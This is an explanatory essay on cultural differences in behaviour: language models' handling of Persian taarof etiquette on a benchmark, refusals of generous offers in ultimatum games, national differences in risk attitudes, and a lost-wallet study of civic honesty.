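When the scenes called for taarof, the models did about as well as people who had not grown up with it. They scored higher in the other scenes, but someone who had never heard of taarof and always answered directly would do well there too, so those scores don't show that the models knew when to leave it out. The models got 52% to 56% of all the scenes right, while a speaker who performed taarof perfectly in every scene, even where it was unwelcome, would have got about 70%.

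The models could handle taarof better than their English responses suggested. When the researchers translated the scenes into Persian, DeepSeek V3's score on those where taarof was expected rose from 36.6% to 68.6%. GPT-4o gained 33 percentage points, Claude 25, Llama 13 and Dorna 11. The English version already set the scenes in Iran, but deleting that detail made little difference to the three larger models' scores. The language of the conversation apparently affected their responses more than the stated setting did. An Iranian who writes to such a model in English may therefore get a response that follows Western manners, even after saying she is in Iran.

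A general measure of politeness would not have detected the problem. Sadr and colleagues ran Llama 3's replies through Polite Guard, an Intel program that classifies text by politeness. The program rated 84.5% of the replies polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% did what Persian etiquette required. In one scene, a co-worker offers to share his lunch, and the model thanks him and says it would love to try some, when Persian etiquette calls for refusing first.

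Some replies were correct for the wrong reasons. In one scene, a woman at a restaurant offers to pay because her friend paid last time, and the friend should insist on paying. GPT-4o did insist, but explained that in "our culture" the man covers the meal. Some non-Iranian volunteers reasoned the same way, although the taarof rule here applies to men and women alike. GPT-4o and Claude both scored about 13 points higher when replying to a woman, and gender stereotypes like this one may partly explain the difference. The judge checked only whether the reply did what etiquette required, so a reply based on a stereotype could be counted as knowledge of taarof.

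### Teaching a model taarof

The researchers then tried to improve Llama 3. Showing it 12 worked examples, without any further training, raised its score where taarof was expected from 37.2% to 57.6%. Training it to imitate correct replies raised the score to 59.0%. Direct Preference Optimization, in which a model learns from pairs of replies to favour the better reply in each pair, worked best and raised the score to 79.5%, close to the native speakers' 81.8%.

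A model that had learned to refuse everything would also have improved on these scenes, so it matters how the model did where taarof was out of place. Its score on those test scenes rose from 63.0% to 70.4%, but there were only 27 of them, so it gave 19 correct replies instead of 17. This suggests that the model did not start refusing everything, but it is weak evidence that the model learned when taarof is out of place.

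If the model had trained on one version of a scene, the researchers kept the other versions out of the test. But the scenes draw on only about 30 kinds of taarof, so many test scenes probably relied on a rule the model had already practised in a different scene. GPT-4 also wrote most of the scenes and some of the training replies, and then judged the results. The trained model may partly have learned GPT-4's version of taarof.

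### How much the scores can bear

The human percentages are rough because each group had 11 people. The gap of almost 40 points between native speakers and non-Iranians is too large to be explained by who happened to take part, but exactly where the heritage speakers fall is much less certain.

The researchers checked GPT-4's judgments by labelling 50 replies themselves, and agreed with it on 94%. With a sample that small, the true agreement could be anywhere from about 84% to 98%. Judging may also be harder in Persian. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that models often refused requests in Persian indirectly, explaining first, and that its AI judge missed refusals that didn't come at the start of a reply. GPT-4 had an advantage over that judge because it had been told what behaviour to look for.

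The expected answers come from writing about etiquette, which may be stricter than everyday life. Native speakers answered differently in nearly one case in five. In one scene, a boss suggests sushi to an employee who is allergic to seafood, and the expected answer is for the employee to keep quiet about the allergy at first. The trained model instead promised to find a sushi restaurant without seafood, and the judge marked it wrong, though an Iranian with the allergy might well have spoken up too.

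*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) objects that politeness rituals are too small a part of a culture to show how well a model fits it. This is a good reason not to treat a TaarofBench score as a measure of how well a model fits Persian culture. The test also covers only part of the skill of taarof, because each scene requires a single reply and a model never has to decide whether a third refusal is sincere.

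The five models date from 2024, and newer ones may do much better. Nobody seems to have published TaarofBench scores for the models of 2026. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, still cites the old results as those of "frontier models". *TARAZ* (2026) includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, but its short-answer questions about Persian culture don't test how a model responds to an offer.

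Sakhaeirad and colleagues tested seven small open models on 81 Persian customs, including taarof. For each custom, the models read one story in which people followed it and another in which they broke it, and had to say whether the people had acted according to tradition. Google's Gemma 3 12B correctly approved 92% of the stories that followed the custom but rejected only 31% of those that broke it. Extra training on Persian text seems to have made this problem worse. Llama 3.1 rejected 73% of the violations, while a version with extra Persian training rejected 30%. The researchers suspect that Persian writers mostly mention their customs with approval, so a model learns to approve of any story that mentions taarof, even one in which the guest accepts at once.

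## Refusing a gift or a generous share of money

A guest who declines dinner out of courtesy can count on her host to ask again, but a refusal in the ultimatum game is final. An experimenter gives one player, the proposer, a sum of money and asks him to offer part of it to a second player, the responder, who knows the full amount. If she accepts, they split the money as he proposed, and if she refuses, both get nothing. They usually play once and anonymously.

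If both players cared only about money, and each knew that about the other, the responder would accept any amount and the proposer would offer as little as he could. University students behave differently. They most often offer half, and they refuse offers of 20% about half the time (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, *“Economic Man” in Cross-Cultural Perspective*, 2005). Some Americans turned down a share that small even when the whole sum was $400. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) reports that people who refuse money typically say afterwards that they had other goals, not that they made a mistake. Economists usually take the goal to be punishing unfairness. On this view, a responder who turns down $2 out of $10 gives up $2 so that someone who treated her badly loses $8.

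This doesn't explain why anyone would refuse $6 out of $10. Yet in two villages in Papua New Guinea, people turned down offers of more than half about as often as offers of less than half.

### Fifteen small-scale societies

In 1996 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich reported that the Machiguenga, who farm in the Peruvian Amazon, offered much less than students do and accepted nearly every offer. To find out whether they were an exception, a group of anthropologists and economists had field researchers run the game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. The researchers first tested whether players understood the rules, then had them divide at least a day's wages.

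Average offers ranged from about 26% to 58%, with the highest in Lamalera, an Indonesian village of whale hunters. These are the results for six of the societies:

| Society | Pairs of players | Average offer | Offers refused | Refusals of offers of 20% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga, Peru | 21 | 26% | 1 | 1 of 10 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 55 | 33% | 13 | 9 of 21 |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | 25 | 38% | 10 | 3 of 6 |
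| Au, Papua New Guinea | 30 | 43% | 8 | 1 of 1 |
| Orma, Kenya | 56 | 44% | 2 | no such offers |
| Aché, Paraguay | 51 | 48% | 0 | 0 of 2 |

People offered more in societies where they bought and sold more in markets, and where they depended more on working with people outside the close family. Together, these two differences accounted for 47% of the variation in average offers. The figure is rough because the researchers ranked the societies by their own judgment, standing in a line and swapping places until nobody needed to move. Players' age, sex, wealth and schooling did not consistently predict their offers, and neither did their attitude to risk in the two societies where the researchers measured it.

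People in Lamalera may be more fair-minded than the Machiguenga, which would be a real difference in values. But players may also have likened the strange game to a familiar situation and done what they would do there. When a Lamalera crew brings in a whale, someone divides it into set portions for the harpooner, the crew, the sailmaker and others. The players there were dividing the equivalent of ten days' wages, which may have felt much like dividing a whale. Henrich and colleagues think it plausible that both explanations apply, to different degrees in different places.

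### A gift that becomes a debt

The Au and the Gnau live near each other but can't understand each other's languages. Both gather wild sago, hunt and keep small gardens. In these villages, a man who accepts a gift has to repay it, even if he never asked for it. Until he does, he ranks below the giver, who may demand repayment at an awkward time or in an unwelcome form, such as a political alliance. So people often refuse very large gifts.

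Henrich and colleagues suggest that the players brought this custom to the game. Some proposers offered more than half because giving raises a person's standing, and responders refused because receiving lowers it. If so, a woman who turned down 60% of the money may well have wanted it, but refused because accepting it would have left her owing somebody a favour under this custom.

But nobody could have collected the debt, because the players didn't know who had made them an offer and they played only once. Perhaps a large offer made them uneasy anyway, much as some Japanese students left the unusual pen in the cup even when nobody could see them. Henrich and colleagues similarly suggest that responders may have felt the same anxiety that an unsolicited gift causes in everyday life.

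The players may also have doubted that their choices would stay secret. They waited together, were free to talk, and came from villages where people eat in public and find it hard to keep a secret or hide anything valuable. In many of the other societies, conversations after the game convinced the researchers that players didn't expect anyone to find out what they had chosen. But the researchers' methods summary lists no interviews after the game among the Au and Gnau, so the debt explanation is based on what anthropologists know of life there, not on what the people who refused said.

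David Tracer, who ran these games in 1998, had long experience of the area. *Market Integration, Reciprocity and Fairness in Rural Papua New Guinea* (Tracer, 2004) gives about equal weight to local beliefs about generosity and debt and to people's unfamiliarity with impersonal transactions. Someone who has only exchanged things with people she knows may treat an unseen partner as a neighbour, or she may find the offer puzzling and refuse it.

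The Au and Gnau also refused only 18 offers between them. If the researchers had tested many more people, the share of offers refused could plausibly have been anywhere from 14% to 44% among the Au and from 23% to 59% among the Gnau. Only seven offers were for 20% or less, and players refused four of them, so some may have been punishing stinginess like anyone else.

Tracer's players may have seen the offers more as gifts because they were told that the money went to the proposer, while players in nine of the other societies were told that it went to the pair. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the Aché were also told that it went to the proposer and refused nothing, although 16% of their proposers offered more than half. It is unknown whether Lamalera responders would have refused more than half, because the researcher there replaced the real offers with invented ones of at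 most half.

### Explaining a game by daily life

The Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, mostly refused low offers. They share meat widely but grudgingly, because they fear gossip and ostracism if they don't. One ethnographer calls this sharing "tolerated theft". Hunters sometimes wait outside the camp until dark so they can sneak meat into their shelters. Henrich and colleagues think many Hadza proposers were trying to avoid sharing, as they would in camp, and that responders punished some of them for it.

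Another experiment, the dictator game, supports this. The second player has to take whatever the first one gives. The Hadza gave 20% on average, compared with 33% when the second player could refuse. The Orma and the Tsimane of Bolivia also gave less when nobody could refuse, but the Hadza cut their offers by the largest proportion.

Still, it's easy to find a custom that fits a result after seeing it. The Hadza share a great deal of meat. If they had offered half, an anthropologist could have cited that sharing as the explanation without mentioning that they grumble about it.

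The evidence from the Orma, who herd cattle in Kenya, is better. They played a game in which each person put money into a common pot, the experimenter added to it, and everyone got an equal share. The Orma immediately called it the "harambee game", after the collections their communities hold to build a school or a road. Richer households are supposed to give more to a harambee, and richer players did put more into the pot. In the ultimatum game, which the Orma didn't connect with the harambee, wealth made no difference. Only 24 people played the pot game, but the harambee explanation led to a specific prediction that could have failed. A similar test for the Au would check whether people who can easily repay a large gift refuse it less often.

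### Refusing too much in Fiji and New Ireland

Most proposers offer half or less, so researchers rarely see how responders react to larger offers. Later experiments avoided this problem by asking each responder, before she knew her offer, which possible offers she would accept.

Alexander Bolyanatz used this method with the Sursurunga, who live on another island of Papua New Guinea. In *Economic Experimental Game Results from the Sursurunga of New Ireland*, he reports that they repay a gift of pork with a piece of exactly the same size, which they measure with the rib of a palm frond. A smaller piece would look stingy, and a larger one would make the recipient uncomfortable.

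Four of the roughly 30 responders accepted only the whole sum, although their custom would suggest refusing it. The Sursurunga also refused equal splits far more often than any other group in the project, which is surprising given that they measure their pork. Knowing that a society disapproves of excessive gifts is evidently not enough to predict how its members will respond to an excessive offer.

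Custom may have mattered more to the people giving money. After the Sursurunga played the dictator game, Bolyanatz asked them whether it had reminded them of anything in their customary life. Of the 15 who said yes, 13 had given between 40% and 60%, compared with 6 of the 13 who said no. But he notes that some of them answered hours later and may have thought of the resemblance only after playing.

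Henrich and Henrich, in *Fairness Without Punishment*, report a weaker version of the Au and Gnau pattern in two villages on Yasawa Island in Fiji. There, 20% of the villagers would refuse an offer of everything and 29% would refuse an offer of nothing, but everyone would accept half. Students at Emory University in Atlanta all refused an offer of nothing, and none refused an offer above 40%.

The 20% comes to about seven people, and little suggests that they were worried about debt. Most of the villagers interviewed couldn't say what the game reminded them of. A few mentioned sharing, but nobody mentioned owing. Nearly all said that half was the proper amount to give. In a third game, where an onlooker could pay to punish a proposer, one or two of the 30 onlookers punished offers of more than half. Onlookers receive no gift, so these people weren't avoiding a debt. They may have objected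 to any unequal split or made a mistake.

Among the villagers who played, 71% would have accepted an offer of nothing, even though almost everyone interviewed said that such an offer would make them sad or angry. Some agreed with this only when the interviewer suggested it. Henrich and Henrich explain the acceptances by how the villages deal with offenders. Once gossip has established that someone has behaved badly, people with a grudge may steal or burn his crops without much risk, and the elders may call a public meeting. Villagers don't usually punish someone on their own judgment alone, and in an anonymous game they can't find out what their neighbours think. An observer would be wrong to take their acceptance as a sign that they were content.

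### Fairness or spite

A responder who turns down $2 out of $10 might be objecting to unfairness, or she might only dislike seeing somebody else do better than her. Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014), in *Fair and Unfair Punishers Coexist in the Ultimatum Game*, looked at how people who refused low offers shared money in the dictator game, where the other player has no say. In two large experiments, they found that some shared fairly and others had refused out of spite. Both kinds of people refuse low offers in the ultimatum game, so a second situation was needed to tell them apart, as with the guests who left the last apple. The motives behind such punishment remain "hotly contested", according to *Individual Differences in Motives for Costly Punishment* (2026).

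Spite doesn't easily explain refusals of generous offers. A responder who accepts $6 out of $10 ends up $2 ahead of the proposer, and if she refuses, both get nothing. Someone who wanted to beat the other player would take the money. A dislike of inequality could explain the refusal, but only if she disliked being $2 ahead more than she liked having $6. The debt explanation likewise requires her to mind owing the proposer more than she values the $6, but she could reasonably feel that way if she expects to repay the gift with interest.

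### The duty to accept

Outside the laboratory, refusing a gift can cause offence. The French anthropologist Marcel Mauss argued in 1925 that gift exchange everywhere rests on the obligations to give, to accept and to repay. Yan (2020), in *Gifts*, describes how the explorers Lewis and Clark rudely turned down some of the presents that Native Americans brought them, suspecting that the givers only wanted something in return. Their hosts, who regarded gifts as the start of a continuing exchange, concluded that the explorers were unfriendly and untrustworthy.

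An Au villager may not want a large gift because accepting it would put her in debt, but refusing it may insult the giver. An anonymous game removes that risk, because the proposer never knows who turned him down. Some of the Au and Gnau may therefore have refused more freely than they would have at home.

Anthropologists disagree about why people repay gifts. Mauss thought that part of the giver's spirit stayed in the gift and had to return to the giver, an idea he took from the Maori. Bronislaw Malinowski, who had studied exchange in the Trobriand Islands, thought people repaid because their partners would otherwise stop giving. If Malinowski was right, people have no reason to worry about debt in a game with an unknown partner, but if Mauss was right, they may still feel obliged to repay.

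Not every gift creates a debt. In parts of India, members of a dominant caste give *dan*, ritual gifts that people of lower castes must accept and are not supposed to repay. Both sides believe that the gift carries away the giver's illness or misfortune, and Yan compares accepting it to swallowing poison. An observer would therefore be wrong to infer that the recipients want the gift or will soon repay it.

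Debt can also matter when the gift is small. In five experiments published in 2011 as *Cross-Cultural Differences in the Refusal to Accept a Small Gift*, Hao Shen, Fang Wan and Robert Wyer found that Asians were more likely than North Americans to refuse a small gift from a casual acquaintance. The Asians were more inclined to think about having to give something back, and they refused because they didn't want to feel indebted if they couldn't. The North Americans mostly decided by how attractive the gift was. An observer who assumed that people refuse gifts they don't like would therefore be right fairly often about the North Americans, but would often misread the Asians.

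Debt is a more natural explanation here than in the ultimatum game, because people meet their acquaintances again. This explanation can be tested, because someone who refuses a colleague's coffee to avoid having to buy the next one should accept the same coffee from a stranger on the last day of a holiday. If she refuses that too, she may not like coffee, or she may be so used to avoiding debts that she no longer considers whether she could be asked to repay them.

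Researchers could separate the explanations for the Au and Gnau refusals in a similar way, by changing who decides on the split. Suppose a responder can have 60% of the money. A neighbour whom she knows might have offered it, or an unknown player, or the experimenter might have drawn the split from a hat, so that nobody gave her anything:

| Why she would refuse 60% | From a neighbour | From an unknown player | Drawn from a hat |
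|---|---|---|---|
| She expects to have to repay it | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts |
| Large gifts make her uneasy, even if nobody can collect | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |
| She objects to unequal shares | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

The Au and Gnau played only with unknown partners, and some of them refused generous shares. If they believed the proposer would never find out who they were, they can't have expected to repay him. Uneasiness about large gifts and a dislike of unequal shares could both still explain the refusals, and only the draw from a hat would distinguish between them.

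## Taking a financial risk

Suppose Ben would pay at most $60, and Lena at most $80, for the same investment, which returns $100 on average but may return nothing. People would usually infer that both dislike risk, since both offer less than $100, and that Lena dislikes it less. But she may dislike risk as much as Ben does and think this investment is less risky than he does.

Elke Weber and Christopher Hsee (1998), in *Cross-cultural Differences in Risk Perception*, separate the two possibilities with a formula from finance:

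price = value − b × perceived risk

Perceived risk is how risky the option seems to the person pricing it, and b is how much she takes off the price for each point of that risk. If Ben and Lena both value the investment at $100 before considering its risk, two different descriptions of Lena fit her price:

| | Perceived risk | b | Price | Price of another $100 investment that both rate at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
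| Ben | 40 | 1 | $60 | $40 |
| Lena, if she sees less risk | 20 | 1 | $80 | $40 |
| Lena, if she minds risk less | 40 | 0.5 | $80 | $70 |

To find out which is true, an observer can ask Lena how risky the investment seems, or offer her the second one. In research cited by Weber and Hsee, for example, entrepreneurs were no more willing than other managers to take risks, but they underestimated how risky their ventures were.

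### Pricing investments in four countries

Weber and Hsee recruited 86 American, 85 Chinese, 81 Polish and 31 German students and asked them to imagine having $20,000 to invest, or a sum with similar buying power in their own country. The students read about 12 investments with stated odds. One had a 56% chance of gaining $4,600, a 38% chance of losing $1,700 and a 6% chance of losing $8,100. Without investing real money, the students named the most they would pay for each investment, then rated its riskiness from 0 to 100.

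The investments were worth $682 on average, and all four groups offered less than that:

| Students | Average price | Average risk rating | Paid less when they saw more risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | $320 | 52.2 | 76% |
| German | just under $320 | 47.4 | 71% |
| Polish | $352 | 46.8 | 70% |
| Chinese | $487 | 41.9 | 67% |

The Chinese students paid the most for the investments, which could mean that they minded risk least, but they also saw the least risk. The researchers therefore fitted the formula to each student's own answers to see whether she paid less for the investments she considered riskier. Most students in every country did, and the shares in the last column don't clearly differ between countries. Weber and Hsee conclude that the Chinese students paid more mainly because the investments seemed safer to them.

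The evidence that the students saw different amounts of risk is stronger than the evidence that they disliked it equally. The last column counts students who took something off their price, whether a little or a lot. When the researchers estimated b itself, the average was 1.59 for the Americans and 0.66 for the Chinese. That difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard, but it is large, so the Chinese students may have both seen less risk and minded it less. The students also named a price before they rated the risk, and someone who has just offered a lot for an investment may, to be consistent, call it safe.

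In *Cross-cultural differences in risk perception*, Bontempo, Bottom and Weber (1997) had students in Hong Kong, Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United States, and professional security analysts in Taiwan, rate the riskiness of lotteries. The ratings differed by nationality but not between students and analysts, so inexperience with finance probably doesn't explain the national differences.

### The cushion hypothesis

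Weber and Hsee suggest that the same investment may seem safer to a student in China because her family and close friends would help cover a heavy loss, while an American would more often have to bear it alone. They call this the cushion hypothesis. If they are right, the investment is in fact safer for the Chinese students, who, like people with insurance, can take more risks without liking risk any better.

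They had proposed the idea to explain the results of an earlier project, Hsee and Weber (1999), *Cross-National Differences in Risk Preference and Lay Predictions*. In its first study, 99 students in Chicago and 110 in Shanghai imagined they had won a lottery. They could take a sure amount, from $400 to $1,600, or flip a coin for $2,000 or nothing. The Chinese version replaced each dollar with one yuan, because students in both cities spent about 300 a month in their own currency. Judging by where they switched from the flip to the sure money, the average American valued the flip at about $600 and the average Chinese student at about 810 yuan.

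The students also predicted one another's choices, and both groups expected Americans to take more risks than Chinese people. The Chinese students' predictions imply that an American would value the flip at about $1,080, which is more than it pays on average. Hsee and Weber think both groups relied on stereotypes, such as that of the adventurous American in Westerns. Chicago Booth's *The Stalemate at the Core of Many Unresolved Disputes* reports that they suggested the stereotypes may once have been accurate but become outdated.

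In the second study, 66 students in Ohio and 65 in Shanghai made three kinds of decisions. They chose between a savings account with a fixed return and a stock that would return either 0% or 8%. They chose between an essay topic with a known mark and a provocative one that would earn either 60 or 100. And they chose between a headache drug with a known effect and one that would shorten a ten-day headache by either eight days or none. Scores ran from 1, for always choosing the safe option, to 4, for always choosing the risky one:

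| Decision | Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | 2.26 | 2.63 |
| Essay | 2.34 | 2.42 |
| Medicine | 2.36 | 2.36 |

Only the investment scores clearly differed. This fits the cushion hypothesis, because relatives can lend money but can't raise a grade or cure an illness. The Chinese students are also unlikely to have just read probabilities differently, since all three decisions involved even odds and such a difference would probably have affected all three scores.

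The researchers then asked the students how many relatives they could approach for help. The Chinese students named an average of 6.5 people who might help with money, compared with 3.4 for the Americans, but both groups named about the same number who would offer emotional support. When the researchers adjusted for the number of financial helpers, the gap in investment choices shrank and was no longer statistically significant. In a later interview with the Chazen Web Journal of International Business, Weber called the social network "a perfect mediator", meaning that it explained the whole gap. The published result is weaker, because some of the gap remained and the study was too small to show that the true remaining gap was zero.

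The test is also indirect, because the researchers did not vary how much financial help the students could expect. A student with many generous relatives may come from a richer family and take more risks for that reason. Researchers could test the hypothesis more directly by offering people the same investment with and without a promise that somebody would cover their losses.

Some of the details fit the hypothesis poorly. The stock in the second study couldn't lose money, so few people would need their relatives' help even after its worst outcome. In the first study, the students also made choices about a smaller prize and about large and small traffic fines. On a scale from 1 to 8, the Chinese students scored 0.84 points higher than the Americans for large fines and only 0.21 higher for small ones, as the hypothesis predicts. But the widest gap, 1.17 points, was for a coin flip for $100,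 and few people would need their family's help after losing the flip.

### Thirty countries, then seventy-six

Weber and Hsee predicted that people in more collectivist countries would see less risk, and their four countries fell in the predicted order. But China and Poland were also poorer than Germany and the United States. L'Haridon and Vieider (2019) point out in *All over the map* that income could explain the prices just as well.

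L'Haridon and Vieider ran an experiment with 2,939 students in 30 countries. The students chose between sure amounts and lotteries, with stakes of up to about €30 adjusted for local prices, and the researchers paid each student based on one of their choices. On average, students in poorer countries took more risks. Standard national scores for individualism and other cultural traits explained almost nothing. But Rieger, Wang and Hens (2015), in *Risk Preferences Around the World*, surveyed people in 53 countries and found that both economic conditions and cultural traits mattered. L'Haridon and Vieider object that this survey asked about gains and losses in different ways, which makes the answers hard to compare.

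In their own main model, a chance p of winning €20 is worth €20 × w(p), where

w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α)

A person with a higher β is more pessimistic about winning. A person with a lower α responds less to changes in the odds. Their estimates imply the following values for a man in the United States and a man in a country with a tenth of its income per head:

| Chance of winning €20 | Average payout | Value in the United States | Value in the poorer country |
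|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8 | €2.50 | €3.40 | €5.00 |
| 1 in 2 | €10.00 | €9.40 | €10.10 |
| 7 in 8 | €17.50 | €16.20 | €15.80 |

The man in the poorer country is much bolder at long odds, slightly bolder at even odds and slightly more cautious when he will probably win. An observer who saw only one of these lotteries could misjudge how the two men differ.

The Chinese and American students made similar choices about gains. The cushion hypothesis could fit this result, because the stakes were small and the researchers supplied any money that students might lose, so nobody needed a relative's help. But we would also expect similar choices if Chinese and American students had no lasting difference in their willingness to take financial risks.

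A much larger survey suggests the opposite. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) used answers from 80,000 people in representative samples from 76 countries. Participants made five hypothetical choices between a sure payment and a 50% chance of a larger one, then rated their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. The overall risk score weighted the two measures roughly equally. The ten most risk-tolerant countries were all in Africa or the Middle East. The United States, Canada and Australia together scored 0.15 standard deviations above the world average, while China, Japan and South Korea were risk averse.

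One reason for the conflict with Hsee and Weber may be that students differ from their compatriots. Another may be that the general question doesn't mention money. People answering it may partly describe the stereotype of their country, and students in both Chicago and Shanghai thought Americans were bolder. l'Haridon and Vieider also argue that the general question measures more than attitudes to risk.

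The national differences are real but modest. Although 78% of country pairs differed significantly, country accounted for only 9% of the variation among individuals. The measure contains random error, so the true share could be higher, perhaps up to three times as high under the researchers' most cautious assumption. Neither project measured how risky people thought the options were, so the results can't show whether people in different countries perceive different levels of risk or differ in how willing they are to accept it.

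### Farmers who prefer the gamble

Researchers long thought poor farmers were reluctant to try new crops because people so close to hunger can't take risks. Henrich and McElreath (2002), in *Are Peasants Risk-Averse Decision Makers?*, tested this with Mapuche farmers in Chile and Sangu farmers and herders in Tanzania. They first offered 26 Mapuche a choice between 1,000 pesos (over a third of a day's wage) and an even chance of 2,000 or nothing. If a farmer chose the gamble, they raised the sure amount for the next round, and if he took the sure amount, they lowered it. After three rounds they could estimate how much the gamble was worth to him.

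On average, the Mapuche valued a gamble with an average payout of 1,000 pesos at 1,400 pesos, while 25 non-Mapuche Chileans from the nearby town valued it at 790. The Sangu, like the Mapuche, preferred risk. Income and land did not predict people's choices, and wealth predicted them marginally at best.

The cushion hypothesis doesn't obviously explain this. Mapuche households are economically quite independent, although neighbours readily lend each other money without interest. The procedure may have encouraged some gambling, because choosing the gamble in one round raised the sure offer in the next. A farmer who noticed this had a reason to gamble again. The stakes were also only part of a day's wage, and someone who enjoys betting that much may still be careful with a harvest.

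Not all small-scale farmers seem to like gambling. *The developmental origins of risk and time preferences* (Amir, Valeggia and colleagues, 2019) found that children of the Shuar, who forage and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon, were more cautious than children in the United States, India and Argentina. Caution can also be mistaken for generosity. McElreath (2004) notes in *Estimating risk aversion from Ultimatum Game data* that a proposer in the ultimatum game may offer more only because he fears a refusal.

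### Mistakes that look like a taste for risk

People sometimes tick the wrong box, misread a question or lose concentration. These random mistakes can make a person look consistently bold or cautious. Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2013), in *Risk aversion relates to cognitive ability*, illustrate this with two women, Ann and Beth, who have the same attitude to risk. Ann never makes mistakes, but Beth sometimes picks the option she likes less.

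Suppose both women value a coin flip for $100 at $45, and Beth slips on one line in five. One researcher gives them a list of five choices between the flip and sure amounts of $10, $20, $30, $40 and $50. Ann takes the flip on the first four lines and the sure money on the last. Beth takes the flip on an average of 4 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = 3.4 lines. Another researcher uses sure amounts from $40 to $80. If both researchers work out the flip's value from the number of times each woman chose it, they get:

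| Sure amounts on the list | Ann chooses the flip | Beth chooses the flip | Ann's apparent value | Beth's apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 to $50 | 4 times | 3.4 times | $45 | $39 |
| $40 to $80 | once | 1.6 times | $45 | $51 |

On the first list, Beth has four chances to take the sure money by mistake and only one to take the flip by mistake, so she looks more cautious than Ann. On the second list she looks bolder, and even seems to like risk, since the flip pays only $50 on average. If a list had as many lines above $45 as below it, her mistakes would cancel out on average.

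Andersson and colleagues gave a large sample of Danes two differently arranged lists of choices between gambles. People with lower cognitive ability seemed more averse to risk on one list and less averse on the other. The researchers conclude that cognitive ability is related to how often people make mistakes, not to how much they like risk.

Comparisons between countries can go wrong in the same way if people in one country make mistakes more often, perhaps because the questions are less familiar. In l'Haridon and Vieider's experiment, choices were more erratic in poorer countries. The estimates in their *Supplement to "All over the map"* imply that a typical error in valuing a €20 lottery was about €3 in the United States and €5 in Cambodia.

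Their lists ran from the lottery's lowest payout to its highest, so someone who answered at random would value any chance of €20 at about €10. That is the average payout at even odds, but four times the average when the chance of winning is one in eight. The researchers estimated errors separately from attitudes to risk, but assumed that people overvalue a lottery by mistake as often as they undervalue it, which can't be quite true near the end of a list. Errors may therefore explain some of the apparent fondness for long odds in poorer countries. They don't easily explain why students in Vietnam, Ethiopia and Nicaragua overvalued even some lotteries that they would probably win, since random answers would have made those values too low.

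Slips may also have narrowed or widened the gaps in Hsee and Weber's first study. The researchers left out self-contradictory sets of answers, about 14% of the Chinese sets and 5% of the American ones. This check would have missed some slips, which would have pulled scores towards 4.5, the middle of the scale. For the large prize and both fines, the Chinese averages were closer to 4.5 than the American ones, so slips could account for part of the difference. But for the small prize the Chinese average was 5.08, compared with 3.91 for the Americans, and random slips alone wouldn't push an average past the middle.

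The students in Weber and Hsee's study named prices instead of working through a list, and they priced every investment twice. Their two sets of prices agreed about equally well in all four countries, so greater carelessness is unlikely to explain why the Chinese students offered more.

Random answering is also unlikely to explain either group's average. A farmer who tossed a coin for each of his three answers would, on average, have seemed to value the gamble at 1,025 pesos, whereas the Mapuche averaged 1,400 and their neighbours 790.

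## Not reporting a lost wallet by email

A man hands a hotel receptionist a wallet, says he found it around the corner and hurries out. It contains a key, a grocery list and three business cards with the owner's name and email address. If the receptionist never emails the owner, she may have kept the wallet for herself, or she may have put it in a drawer for him to collect.

In *Civic honesty around the globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019) staged this scene 17,303 times in 355 cities in 40 countries, at places such as hotels, banks, museums, post offices and police stations. Some wallets, chosen at random, held the local equivalent of $13.45, and others held no money. Each wallet had its own email address, and the researchers measured honesty by whether anyone wrote to that address within 100 days.

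Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with it. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tried $94.15, and reporting rose from 46% with no money to 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with the larger one. Only 29% of 279 economists asked to predict the American results expected reporting to rise with the amount. The researchers' explanation is that keeping a wallet feels more like stealing when it has money in it. In the same three countries, employees were also about nine percentage points more likely to report a wallet with a key, which is useful only to its owner. So employees there emailed partly out of concern for the owner, which supports using emails as a measure of honesty.

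China came last. Employees there reported 7% of the wallets without money and, according to the South China Morning Post's *Are people in China less honest than Americans and Europeans?*, just over 20% of those with money.

### What the researchers claimed about countries

According to the same newspaper article, the project's main purpose was not to rank countries. The University of Michigan's press release, *Moral concerns override desire to profit from finding a lost wallet* (2019), is about the effect of money and gives no ranking. But the researchers did compare countries, and called reporting rates an "objective measure" of civic honesty. They noted that the rates ranged from 14% to 76% and that differences in national wealth left most of this variation unexplained.

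Tannenbaum, Cohn and colleagues have since relied more heavily on the comparison between countries. In *What Do Cross-Country Surveys Tell Us About Social Capital?*, they use the wallets to judge surveys of trust, and find that countries with higher reporting rates also score higher on trust. Reporting rates also help predict economic development and government effectiveness. This suggests that the rates measure something important, but some of the correlation could arise because people in richer countries are more used to emailing strangers.

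The researchers could study the effect of money by comparing Chinese employees with one another, because their email habits were presumably similar. But to compare countries, they had to assume that a Chinese receptionist and an equally honest Swiss one were equally likely to send an email.

The researchers had already seen this assumption fail in Japan. *China Derangement Syndrome*, an essay defending China's reputation, quotes Tannenbaum as saying that they planned to include Japan but dropped it after a pilot. People there took wallets to a nearby police booth instead of contacting the owner, so the researchers couldn't match wallets to the places where they had left them. If they had kept Japan, its low email rate would have made careful people look dishonest.

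### Going back for the wallets

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling controversies over civic honesty measurement*, repeated the experiment with 496 wallets in ten Chinese cities, including the eight in the original. They had observers watch what employees did, and later went back to collect the wallets. The essay gives these results:

| Outcome | Wallets without money | Wallets with money |
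|---|---|---|
| Employee emailed the owner | 22.2% | 32.7% |
| Researchers recovered the wallet | 77.0% | 78.6% |
| Researchers recovered it with everything inside | 75.0% | 65.7% |

Overall, 27% of the employees emailed and 78% of the wallets came back. The email rates are about twice as high as the original ones, although Yang and colleagues describe them as similar. The rates are still far below those in most other countries.

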